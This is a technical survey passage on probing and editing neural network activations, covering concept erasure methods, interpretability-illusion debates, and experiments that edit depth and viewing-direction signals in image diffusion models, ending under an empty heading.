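In the crate network, 2*u* − *v* gives the exact distance in every photograph, so it is a perfect linear probe. If a researcher projects out its direction, (2, −1)/√5, the hidden state for the crate at 2 metres changes from (2, 2) to (1.2, 2.4). The removal looks complete because the probe now outputs 0 for every picture, but *u* is still proportional to distance, now 0.6 times it. The network therefore still scales people with distance, but draws them all 1.67 times too tall.

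Gradient edits have the same problem. Starting from (2, 2), the smallest change that raises this probe's output to 8 metres moves the state to (4.4, 0.8). The network then draws a person 182 pixels tall, the correct height for a depth of 4.4 metres. No photograph could produce that state either, because *u* and *v* are equal for every photograph.

As the crate moves away, the hidden state moves along (1, 1). A researcher could find that direction by subtracting the average activation for near pictures from the average for far ones. Replacing each state's component along it with the mean component turns every state into (5, 5), which does remove the distance. Savietto and colleagues compared directions from averages with directions from probes in three vision-language models, for colours and for combinations of colour and shape. The directions from averages consistently steered the models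 better. They suspect that probes exploit shortcuts in the training images, but even a probe with no errors can point the wrong way, as in the crate network. Averages can also mislead, because if near pictures tend to be brighter, the difference between the averages will include brightness.

### Removing more than one direction

A real layer may encode depth along many directions, perhaps some for rooms and others for landscapes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties of words from BERT, a language model. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until a new classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

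As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives some of their results in percent.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, unedited | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
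| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

A probe could tell fairly well whether a word started a phrase (always guessing the more common answer would be right 59.3% of the time), yet removing that information did not make BERT's word predictions less accurate. In a second experiment, which hid the word BERT had to predict, removing the phrase information lowered accuracy by less than one point. Part of speech mattered much more, and removing it lowered accuracy by about 28 points more than removing random directions did.

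The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. BERT's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing that many at random is enough to eliminate most of the model's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the edited model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the edit must have destroyed other information as well.

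*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that does the removal in one step. It relies on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. That in turn is the same as saying that no number in the activation vector has any covariance with the label. The method removes this covariance with

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\,W\,(h - \mu)$$

where μ is the average activation. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part that covaries with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from *h* removes the covariance, and no other linear edit that does so changes the activations less on average. In the crate network, it turns every state into (5, 5) at once.

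The derivation of the formula doesn't require class labels, so researchers can use distance itself as the label. After the formula is applied, no linear predictor fitted by least squares can do better than guessing the average distance. But the activations may still covary with inverse distance. Adding inverse distance as a second label would remove that covariance too, and would erase at most one more direction.

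The guarantee has other limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that after LEACE makes the averages equal, a linear score may still rank examples better than chance. Suppose a score is −1 for 90% of near pictures and 9 for the other 10%, and 1 for 90% of far pictures and −9 for the other 10%. Both averages are zero, yet a random far picture outscores a random near one 81% of the time. Later layers aren't linear, so they may be able to recover even more information about depth.

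### Incomplete removal and collateral damage

An edit should change the depth information completely and leave everything else alone. These aims conflict because a more powerful edit tends to damage other information. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that it is then hard to tell which loss changed the model's behaviour.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the conflict in BERT. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", in which the verb should agree with "boy" and not with "keys". They edited whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested the result with fresh probes trained on separate data. In that data they had made the two nouns' numbers independent, so that a probe for one couldn't lean on the other. Completeness is 1 if the fresh probe's predictions for the subject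 are what the edit intended, and selectivity is 1 if its predictions for the other noun don't change. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different quantity.) Reliability combines the two:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

The table shows the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
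| RLACE, another linear removal method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep, a linear edit that sets the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM, a gradient edit | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD, a gradient edit | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

After a removal, the fresh probe should give singular and plural a probability of 50% each. Completeness would be 0.33 if the probe still gave one of them a probability of 83%. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as the repeated projection but reaches perfect completeness, because it moves each activation across the boundary instead of onto it.

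Canby and colleagues suggest that removal itself is the problem. A subject is either singular or plural, so no sentence produces an activation that lacks grammatical number, and the fresh probes were never trained on one. The removal methods' low scores may therefore reflect the probes' errors on unfamiliar activations as much as any information left behind. The same applies to depth, because every visible surface is at some distance. Changing the distance encoded in the network is therefore a more natural test than removing it.

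The ranking also changed with the layer. Gradient edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable only in layers 10 to 12. These results come from one language model and two properties with two values each, so researchers can't use them to choose an edit for a depth map. They will have to measure completeness and selectivity for their own model and layer.

### Later layers may rebuild the signal

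Even completely removing depth from a layer may have no effect if the model can get the information elsewhere. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a finding by McGrath and others that some parts of large language models stay inactive until an earlier part fails, then perform its function. A vision transformer could also recover depth at one position by attending to others. In an image generator, the next denoising step recomputes all activations from the latent, so an edit made at one step may not last.

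To check whether depth information returns after the edit, researchers can train new probes on every later layer. Reusing the probe that supplied the direction would be circular, since the edit is bound to lower its score. If depth comes back, they can erase it again wherever it reappears. *LEACE* proposes doing this at every layer in turn, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. However, editing more layers increases the risk of unintended damage to the model's other computations.

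### Edits that leave the natural range

Real inputs produce only some of the possible activations, and these often lie along a curve. Suppose a layer encodes distance as an angle, with near at (1, 0), far at (0, 1) and the middle distance at (0.71, 0.71). A straight path from near to far passes through (0.5, 0.5), which no picture produces. The later layers' response to that point is poor evidence of how they treat middle distances.

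Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths between two activations *h*<sub>0</sub> and *h*<sub>1</sub>:

$$\pi_{\text{straight}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1$$

$$\pi_{\text{curved}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,c_0 + t\,c_1\big)$$

Here *t* runs from 0 to 1, *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> are the positions of the endpoints along a fitted curve, and *s* maps a position on the curve to an activation.

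Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along curved and straight paths in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers form a loop. When they steered along the loop, the model's preferred answer moved through the days in order. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't next to each other. They also measured how far the answers strayed from the unedited model's. For weekdays, the figure was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight one. Across four such tasks, the curved path did 2.8 times better on average.

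Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small network trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. Halfway along the straight path, the decoded frames showed a blurred car or one in no clear place, and then the car jumped to its destination. On the curved path, the car drove smoothly up the hill. They also report that distances along the curve match distances between the network's outputs almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence than the frames, because for this network they computed the "output" from the activations, by comparing each one with the average activation for each position of the car.

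A blurred or broken picture after straight steering therefore doesn't prove that the layer lacks a depth signal. Replacing a direction by its mean can also fail, because if the activations form a loop, their mean lies in the empty centre. Curved steering requires fitting a curve, and to do that researchers must know in advance how the values relate to each other, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge. That is easy for one object at ten known distances and much harder for a depth map with a different distance at every pixel.

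### Dormant directions

An edit can also produce exactly the change a researcher hopes for in a network that doesn't use depth. For example, a hidden state might have two numbers. The first, *a*, is 0 for a near picture and 1 for a far one, but the network never uses it to compute the output. The second, *b*, is 0 for every picture, and the output equals *b*, so the output is always 0 regardless of distance.

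Now patch from the far picture, (1, 0), into the near one, (0, 0), along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The far picture extends 1/√2 along this direction and the near one 0, so the patched state is

$$(0, 0) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

and the output moves to 0.5, as if the network had responded to the greater distance.

| Patched from the far picture | Hidden state | Output |
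|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| *a* only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| *b* only | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The patch measures a difference in *a* and writes half of it into *b*. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like *b* dormant, because it can change the output but never varies on real inputs. They warn that an algorithm searching for the direction with the most effect may well find a mixture like that of *a* and *b*.

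Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this in GPT-2 Small, a language model, which had to name the recipient in sentences where two people go somewhere and one gives the other a present or a drink. They used an algorithm to find a direction in one layer. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer strengthened the preference by 8%. The next step in the model multiplies this layer's 3,072 numbers by a matrix that discards at least 2,304 dimensions. When they removed the discarded part from their direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. For comparison, they found a direction in the running total to which all the layers add. Patching along that direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and by 127.5% without the discarded part.

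In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that good directions also fail the test. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, whose hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*) and whose output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, and its direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part of that direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this new direction keeps only 20% of the effect, raising the output from 1 to 1.8 when it should reach 5.

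Wu and colleagues also object to the measure, because a model whose confidence in the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25% would score about 50% while giving the same answer. The disputed direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several parts of a model usually contribute to an answer, so a part that reliably moves the answer halfway matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

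Much of the dispute is about description. Makelov and colleagues accept that in a toy network, the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on how one draws the axes. In the network with *a* and *b*, the output can also be written as

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b) - \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

which describes two signals that both track depth and always cancel. Wu and colleagues would count that as a real and interesting fact about the network. But under either description, distance makes no difference to the output on any real picture. Patching the whole state reveals this, and researchers can do it without settling which directions are faithful. The test with the ignored part is better treated as a warning than as a verdict.

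### A checklist for depth interventions

Besides training fresh probes and patching the whole layer, researchers who edit a depth signal should make the following checks.

1. Compare the depth direction with random directions, including some with the same variance. Elazar and colleagues matched only the number of directions. If an activation vector has 1,000 numbers and a total variance of 1,000, a random direction has a variance of about 1. Removing a depth direction with a variance of 50 erases 50 times as much variation, so it would probably do more harm even if it had nothing to do with depth. Steering can be unfair in the opposite way. A push of length 10 is only 1.4 standard deviations along that depth direction but 10 along the random one.
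2. Vary the strength. In the crate network, raising *u* from 2 to 3.5, 5 and 8 shrinks the person from 400 pixels to 229, 160 and 100. If nothing happens until the edit is so strong that the whole picture falls apart, the cause is probably damage. A sudden jump is less clear, because a straight path across a curved code can cause one.
3. Push in both directions. If adding the direction moves objects away, subtracting it should bring them closer. An edit that makes objects look farther away with either sign may only be blurring them.
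4. Measure the finished picture with an independent depth estimator. Suppose MiDaS supplied the labels for the probe and tends to mistake dark surfaces for distant ones. The probe may learn darkness, the edit will then darken the picture, and MiDaS will report greater depth. A second estimator may share the mistake, so it also helps to check by hand whether objects have changed size or now overlap differently.
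5. Check that unrelated properties stay the same, such as the identity of the objects, their colours and the style of the picture. Apparent size and height in the frame don't belong on this list, since they ought to change when an object moves away.
6. Use the model's own output as the outcome, not a probe's reading in a later layer. For a model that answers questions about pictures, the outcome is the answer, and running the same questions with a blank image shows how many it can get right from the text alone.

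## Changing depth inside Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues used their trained probes to edit Stable Diffusion v1's activations while it generated pictures. Some edits moved the outline of the main object, as with the motorbike, and others moved the whole depth map. Both kinds brought the finished pictures much closer to the chosen targets, so the edited activations affect where things appear. It's less clear that they do this by representing depth, because nearly all the edits moved depth values around the frame without making anything nearer or farther.

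### From a shifted map to a new picture

Each edit starts with a finished picture, TRACER's outline of its main object, and MiDaS's estimate of its depth. The procedure then has four steps.

1. Shift the outline or the depth map by 90 to 120 pixels sideways and by 90 to 120 pixels up or down, with the distances and directions chosen at random. A shifted depth map leaves strips empty at two sides, so fill them with the values at the map's edge.
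2. Start the generation again with the same weights, prompt, starting noise and random seed.
3. Each time the U-Net reaches a layer chosen for editing, stop it before the layer passes on its activations. Adjust them until the frozen probe outputs the shifted target, then let the network continue from the adjusted activations.
4. After the last edited denoising step, let the generation finish normally. Run TRACER or MiDaS on the new picture and compare the result with the target.

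Five random targets for each of the 371 test pictures give 1,855 edits of each kind. (One caption gives 1,851 for the outlines.)

| | Outline of main object | Depth map |
|---|---|---|
| Layers edited | 9 self-attention layers in the half of the U-Net that enlarges the grid | All 16 self-attention layers |
| Denoising steps edited | First 5 of 15 | First 3 of 15 |
| Score | Dice (higher is better) | RMSE (lower is better) |
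| Median with no edit | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Median with the edit | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The "no edit" row compares the original picture with the shifted target. It measures how far the target is from what the model would have drawn without the edit.

The probes are linear, which limits what an edit can do. If a depth probe has weights *w*, the gradient of its loss *L* with respect to the activation at position *i* is

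$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = s_i\, w$$

where the number *s<sub>i</sub>* depends on how far the probe's output around that position is from the target. Every position has the same direction of change, and only the amount and the sign differ. Plain gradient steps would therefore write the shifted map into the activations along *w* and leave everything at right angles to *w* alone.

Chen and colleagues used Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the steps so that every number in the activation moves at roughly the same speed. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the probe's weights are 0.9 and 0.1. To raise the probe's output by 1, plain gradient steps add about 1.10 to the first number and 0.12 to the second, while Adam adds about 1 to each. Adam therefore changes the second number about eight times as much as plain gradient steps do, even though that number barely affects the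 probe's output. If that number encodes texture, the edit may also change the texture.

### How far the pictures followed

The objects are probably large, which would explain a Dice score as high as 0.46 between an object and an outline that should be in different places. If a square object 325 pixels wide moves 105 pixels sideways and 105 down, its old and new outlines have a Dice score of 0.46. If the edit moved it only 50 pixels each way, its score against the target would be 0.69. The median is therefore consistent with objects typically moving about half the distance, but also with objects moving the whole distance and changing shape on the way.

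The depth edits worked better than their median error of 0.63 may suggest. Even on unedited pictures, the probes' output differed from MiDaS's depth map by an average of 0.53 at step 5, and the probes were less accurate at earlier steps. An edit makes the probe output the target exactly, so even if the finished picture always followed the probe as closely as it does without an edit, one would still expect an error of more than 0.5 against the target. The median is close to that. The outline edits fell further short of the probes' accuracy on unedited pictures, which was a Dice score of 0.84 at step 5.

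An edit could also beat the no-edit baseline by flattening the scene, though this probably explains little of the improvement. When a picture has a near object in the wrong place, the error counts twice, once where the object is and once where it should be. A picture with no depth has only the second error. The best probe on the untrained copy of the network, which could have learned little more than the average depth, had an RMSE of 0.95, so flattening alone might reduce the error from 1.02 to about 0.95.

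### Why the early steps matter

Chen and colleagues found that edits late in generation couldn't effectively move the main object. Extending the edits beyond the first five steps for outlines, or the first three for depth, had almost no further effect.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. If an edit changes the predicted noise by Δε, the model's current estimate of the finished picture changes by

$$\Delta \hat{z}_0 = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\;\Delta\epsilon$$

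When α<sub>t</sub> is 0.1 and the latent is mostly noise, the factor in front is 3. When α<sub>t</sub> is 0.9, it is 0.33, so the same change in the prediction has a ninth of the effect. By then the latent also contains the object in its old place. An edit made early enough changes the latent itself, so a depth edit confined to three steps can persist through the other twelve.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, measured the effect of timing with a different kind of edit. They trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion v1.4. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few concept vectors from a large collection, in this case 10 or 20 vectors out of 5,120. They labelled each concept with the objects that appeared in the finished pictures where the concept had been active. To move an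 apple into the bottom right quarter of a picture, they added the apple concepts to the activations there and subtracted them everywhere else:

$$a'_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij} + \beta\,\lVert z_{ij}\rVert \sum_c f_c & \text{inside the quarter} \\ a_{ij} - \sum_c f_c & \text{outside it} \end{cases}$$

Here *f<sub>c</sub>* are the vectors for the concepts labelled "apple", *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the list of concept strengths at that position, and β sets the strength of the edit.

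They tried this with ten kinds of object and all four quarters, and used CLIPSeg, a separate segmentation model, to find the object's centre in the finished picture. Edits with no effect would score 25%, because the object would already be in one of the four target quarters. Edits put the object in the right quarter 80% of the time in the early stage, 35% in the middle stage and 23% at the end. In one middle-stage edit meant to move a large book to the top left, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the top left became another book.

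The edit strength, β, was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so weaker edits may explain some of the drop from 80% to 35%. But the middle-stage edits already distorted the pictures, which suggests that stronger ones would have done more damage without moving the object.

The early strength is a separate problem. No single concept strength at a position can exceed the length of the whole list, so a value of 4,000 times that length is at least 4,000 times larger than any the position had before the edit. Tinaz and colleagues suspect they needed such a strong edit because information was bypassing it. They edited the bottleneck, the U-Net's smallest grid, but skip connections carry activations from the first half of the network to the second without passing through it. Each denoising step also runs the network a second time with an empty prompt, and they didn't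 edit that run. An edit strong enough to overwhelm the information from both routes shows that the concept can override the layout, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the layout normally depends on the concept.

Leakage may also explain why Chen and colleagues got better results for depth when they edited all the self-attention layers, since this left fewer routes around the edit. But because they overwrote the depth signal in each layer separately, their result doesn't show which layers matter, or whether a change in one layer would reach the next on its own.

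Methods for controlling image generators also intervene early in denoising. *DepthArb* (2026) aims to get the overlaps between objects right in two later generators, SDXL and FLUX, and guides the picture only during the first 30% of denoising. This design choice does not test an internal signal, but it is consistent with the view that the arrangement of a scene settles early.

Tinaz and colleagues could predict some of the layout from the first step. The areas they predicted for the objects named in the prompt had an average overlap of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished picture, measured as a share of the two areas combined (a Dice score of 0.41). At that step, the model's own estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable. This is some evidence that the activations contain a layout before the estimate does, although a trained probe might find structure in the estimate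 that people can't see.

### Position or distance?

Sliding a whole depth map across the frame is a weak test of distance because, apart from the strips at the edges, the target contains the same depth values in different places. Turning a camera slightly left and up would have nearly the same effect, moving everything right and down in the frame without bringing anything nearer or farther.

Suppose the probe's direction marks only which positions belong to the foreground, and doesn't encode depth. Foreground objects are usually near, so the probe would still predict depth quite well. The edit would move the foreground marks, the model would draw the foreground in the new place, and the depth map from MiDaS would shift as the researchers wanted. A direction that encodes sharp focus could produce the same result, and Chen and colleagues note that some of Stable Diffusion's pictures show a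 sharp object against a blurred background.

The comparison with no edit shows that the pictures moved towards the targets, but not that the edits had to use the probe's direction. An edit with random content would be unlikely to move a motorbike to a chosen spot. But the shifted map contains the motorbike's shape, and writing that shape into the activations along almost any direction might be enough to make the model draw something there. A control could replace the probe's weights with random ones, write the same shifted maps into the activations along that random direction, keep the edits the same size, and score the pictures again. Chen and colleagues report no such control.

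The worry is plausible, because edits unrelated to layout can still change it in the early steps. When Tinaz and colleagues added a "cartoon" concept at every position during the early stage, the composition of the pictures changed considerably, but they didn't become cartoons. The same kind of edit in the middle stage changed the style and left the composition alone. So a change in layout isn't enough to show that an edit acted on a layout signal. These edits had no target position, however, so they don't show that a random direction could move an object to a chosen place.

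Another weakness is that MiDaS supplied the labels for the probes, the maps that became the targets, and the scores for the results. TRACER had the same three roles for the outlines. This hardly matters for position, since anyone can see that the motorbike has moved, but it matters more for distance because the probes may have learned MiDaS's mistakes. A second depth estimator would have been an easy check.

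### Pushing an object back

A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing distance. They copied the main object's region of a depth map and pasted it beside the original, so that the target had two objects at the same depth. They then moved the copy farther away in stages, shrinking its outline at the greater distances to keep the perspective consistent.

Stable Diffusion drew a second object in the chosen place, and the object looked farther away as the target distance grew. It also became blurred in two of the examples and smaller in another.

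The smaller size is poor evidence that the model was using depth, because the target already contained a smaller outline. A model that only fills in outlines would also have drawn a smaller object. The blur could be better evidence. A depth map contains no information about focus, so if the edit changed only depth, the model must have blurred the object because it was farther away. But the edit may have changed more than depth. Distant things are often blurred in Stable Diffusion's pictures, so a probe trained on them could easily give some weight to a blur signal, and pushing an activation towards "far" would then add blur directly.

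Chen and colleagues made the experiment's targets by hand, which they say makes the test hard to extend to the whole dataset. They show a few examples and give no overall score, so readers can't tell how often the edit failed.

A better test would change the copy's distance without changing its outline. An object that covers the same pixels from twice as far away has to be twice as large. A model that used the signal as depth might therefore turn a toy car into a real one, or at least move the point where its wheels meet the ground, while a model that used the signal as an outline should leave the object unchanged. There is good evidence that the edited signals control position in Stable Diffusion v1, but until somebody runs a test like this on many pictures, the evidence that they control distance is limited to a few suggestive pictures.

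### Guidance through the noisy image

Another group had already used a diffusion model's depth signal to change its pictures. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *DAG*, wanted generated bedrooms and churches to have more plausible geometry. They trained small non-linear predictors to read depth from the activations of a diffusion model, using only 100 labelled images. One predictor received activations from five blocks of the network and the other from a single block. During generation, they treated the first predictor's depth map as correct and nudged the noisy image *x<sub>t</sub>* in whatever direction would bring the second predictor into agreement:

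$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t) - \omega\,\nabla_{x_t} L,\ \Sigma_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

Here *L* is the disagreement between the two depth maps, ω is the strength of the guidance, and μ<sub>θ</sub> and Σ<sub>θ</sub> are the mean and variance that the model would normally use for the next, slightly cleaner image. A second kind of guidance used another diffusion model, trained on depth maps, to make the predicted depth look more realistic.

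Kim and colleagues scored the results by measuring the distance between the distribution of depth maps from 5,000 generated pictures and the distribution from real ones, where lower is better. For bedrooms, the distance fell from 15.71 to 13.93 with both kinds of guidance, to 15.27 with only the agreement between the predictors, and to 14.18 with only the second model. Most of the gain therefore came from a network trained separately on depth maps. For churches, the distance fell less, from 17.69 to 17.31. One depth estimator, DPT, supplied both the training labels and the scores, as MiDaS did in Chen and colleagues' study.

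Even a large gain would not show that the model uses its depth signal, because the guidance changes the image that goes into the network. Suppose we train a probe on *v*, the crate network's unused number, and then alter the photograph until the probe reads 8 metres. We can only do that by making the crate look farther away, which also raises *u*. The network then draws a smaller person because of *u*, but it would look as if it had responded to *v*. Chen and colleagues avoided this mistake by changing the activations directly.

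Chen and colleagues also point out that their edits can aim for a particular depth map, which Kim and colleagues' guidance can't do. *Readout Guidance* (2023), a later guidance method, can. It trains small networks to read depth, among other properties, from the activations of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the newer SDXL, both kept frozen, with MiDaS again supplying the labels. At each generation step, it adjusts the noisy image to bring the depth reading closer to a map taken from another picture. This suggests that SDXL also encodes depth while it generates. But because the gradient again runs back to the noisy image, the method would work even if SDXL never used that depth information.

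The two early studies seem to conflict on whether depth information is available at high noise levels. Kim and colleagues found no useful depth information at noise levels of 800 and above, on a scale up to 1,000. Chen and colleagues edited depth at three of their 15 steps, and if the steps were evenly spaced, all three were at noise levels above 850.

The likely explanation is that the two groups were predicting different things. Kim and colleagues added noise to real photographs and tried to recover the photograph's depth. At such high noise, little of the photograph is left, so no predictor could do well. Chen and colleagues predicted the depth of the picture the model went on to generate from the noise, so their probes could detect some depth even at the first step. The probes were still least accurate at that step, which is a drawback for edits that depend on them.

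### Newer generators and generators with a depth input

Nobody appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues' depth edits on a newer generator. In a student project, *From Pixels to Pictures*, Kulkarni, Tsai and colleagues repeated the probing on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and got the same Dice score of 0.85 for the main object. They used 617 pictures, the same number Chen and colleagues had after filtering, so the two datasets may well be the same. They left the depth edits for future work.

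Kulkarni and colleagues added a probe for shading. Its output had a correlation of 0.64 with the estimated shading of the finished picture, compared with 0.74 for their depth probe. So a linear probe can read at least one picture cue from the same layer almost as well as it can read depth. If the directions for shading and depth overlap, an edit to depth will also change the shading, so it would be useful to measure that overlap in any repeat of the experiment.

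Tinaz and colleagues expect newer generators to learn similar concepts, because they think the concepts come mostly from the training objective rather than the architecture. They also expect edits to leak less in transformers, which could make such a test cleaner than in the U-Net. But an edit that works in one model may not work in another. When Ding edited viewing direction in PixArt-α, a transformer, the viewpoint didn't change to match.

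Studying the depth-input variant of Stable Diffusion 2.0 doesn't show whether a model without that input uses the depth it encodes. The variant's developers fine-tuned it with depth maps, so it learned to draw scenes that fit them, and changing the map changes the picture. Similarly, if we gave the crate network the true distance as a second input and trained it further, it would learn to use that input. We still wouldn't know whether the original network, which had only the photograph, was using the distance it encoded.

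The depth-input variant could still help to interpret the results from version 1. Researchers could give it the same shifted depth maps as input and score its pictures with MiDaS, which would show how small the error gets when a generator has been trained to follow a depth map. An error near 0.6 would mean that the edits to version 1, with their median of 0.63, worked about as well as could be expected, while an error near 0.2 would make that median much less impressive.

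## A viewing-direction code that does not control the generated view

When Chen and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion's activations, objects moved in the finished pictures. Ding tried to turn the camera in PixArt-α's pictures by editing the plane that encodes viewing direction, but the camera hardly moved. The edit did change what later layers encode about direction, so the signal reaches those layers but does not control the view. Only the toy network had illustrated this combination so far.

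### Removing the plane

PixArt-α has 28 layers, called blocks, numbered 0 to 27. The shared plane appears abruptly at block 6, so Ding edited it there. The edits changed only the small squares at the centres of the two spheres, about 10 of the grid's 1,024 positions in total. In the first edit, Ding set the activations' coordinates in the plane to their training average. Ding then used linear decoders trained on unedited pictures to read the direction from the spheres' activations at each later block.

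As controls, Ding made the same edit in a random plane, along the two directions outside the original plane with the most variance, and along the top six such directions, which together have at least as much variance as the original plane. The table gives the average error in degrees over 672 test views and the change in the model's predicted noise.

| Edit at block 6 | Share of variance | Error, block 7 | Error, block 12 | Error, block 27 | Change in predicted noise |
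|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.7 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Plane averaged out | 31% | 36.6 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 3.75 |
| Top two other directions averaged out | 16% | 8.3 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 8.91 |
| Top six other directions averaged out | 34% | 8.8 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 14.28 |
| Random plane averaged out | 0.2% | 7.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 0.68 |
| Plane rotated by 180° | – | 95.2 | 46.7 | 28.8 | 2.61 |
| Random plane rotated by 180° | – | 27.1 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 1.71 |

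Averaging out the plane raises the decoders' error at block 7 from 7 to 37 degrees. Averaging out the six other directions leaves the error near 9 degrees, even though that edit disturbs the predicted noise almost four times as much, so general damage can't explain the rise to 37. Unfamiliar activations probably don't explain it either, since the six-direction edit also produces them.

Ding concludes that direction information in later blocks passes largely through the plane. This is fair for block 7 but overstated for the blocks after it, because by block 12 the error is back down to 15 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. The edited positions can probably recover the direction through attention to the rest of the picture, which Ding did not edit, but no experiment traced the source of the recovered information.

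The last column shows that the model's output depends much less on the plane than on the six other directions, even though the plane has nearly as much variance. This suggests that the plane does not control the generated view.

### Rotating the plane

Averaging erases the direction, while a rotation tries to replace it. With *W*<sub>o</sub> for the part of the plane's map that belongs to one sphere, and **u**(α) for the pair (cos α, sin α), Ding added

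$$W_o\,[\mathbf{u}(\alpha + 180^\circ) - \mathbf{u}(\alpha)] = -2\,W_o\,\mathbf{u}(\alpha)$$

to that sphere's activations. If block 7 took its direction from the plane alone, the decoder would report the opposite direction, an error of 180 degrees. Instead the decoded directions were about 90 degrees from both the old direction and the new one. By the last block the error had fallen to 29 degrees, so the original direction had mostly returned.

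A simple model would explain both edits. Suppose the decoder at block 7 gets a contribution *p* **u**(α) from the plane and *q* **u**(α) from everything else in the activations. Its total is then

| Edit | Total |
|---|---|
| None | (*p* + *q*) **u**(α) |
| Plane averaged out | *q* **u**(α) |
| Plane rotated | (*q* − *p*) **u**(α) |

If *p* and *q* are about equal, averaging leaves a weaker signal that still points the right way, while rotation leaves almost nothing but noise, which is off by 90 degrees on average. Ding didn't test this explanation.

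Rotating a random plane by the same amount also raised the error at block 7, to 27 degrees. Activations normally vary very little in that plane, so some of the 95 degrees may come from the size of the change, but most must come from its direction.

### Clamping the plane during generation

To see whether the plane controls the view, Ding had to generate whole pictures, starting from scenes with a known viewing direction. This required inversion, which runs the sampler backwards from a finished picture to find noise that would produce it. Each backward step computes

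$$z_{t+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat{z}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

where α<sub>t+1</sub> comes from the noise schedule and has nothing to do with the viewing angle. The step is only approximate, because an exact reversal would need the noise predicted at *z*<sub>t+1</sub>, which isn't known yet. Ding ran 16 renders back to noise level 800 out of 1,000 and generated them again without any edit. Eight came back faithfully. The other eight were already clearly wrong, and Ding excluded them.

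On the faithful eight, Ding clamped the plane at every denoising step in blocks 2 to 12. If *c* is the current position in the plane, α<sub>0</sub> the true direction and Δ the requested turn, the edit adds

$$W\,[\mathbf{u}(\alpha_0 + \Delta) - c]$$

to the activations in the two squares. This sets the coordinates to the target instead of pushing them further each time, so repeated edits don't build up. To measure the view in the result, Ding looked for the most similar render of the same scene from a known camera.

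| Requested turn | Average change of view | Largest change of view |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.9° | 7.2° |
| 180° | 1.0° | 4.5° |

The spheres' sizes also indicate that the view did not turn. In true renders, a 90-degree turn typically reduces the ratio of the blue sphere's area to the red sphere's to about 39% of its original value. In the clamped pictures, the ratio rose by about 7%. Clamping the viewing-direction plane did change the spheres' material, the shadows and the ground texture. Clamping a random plane changed the pictures little and never changed the view. So the viewing-direction plane affects the output, but clamping it does not change the viewing direction.

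### Guidance towards a new view

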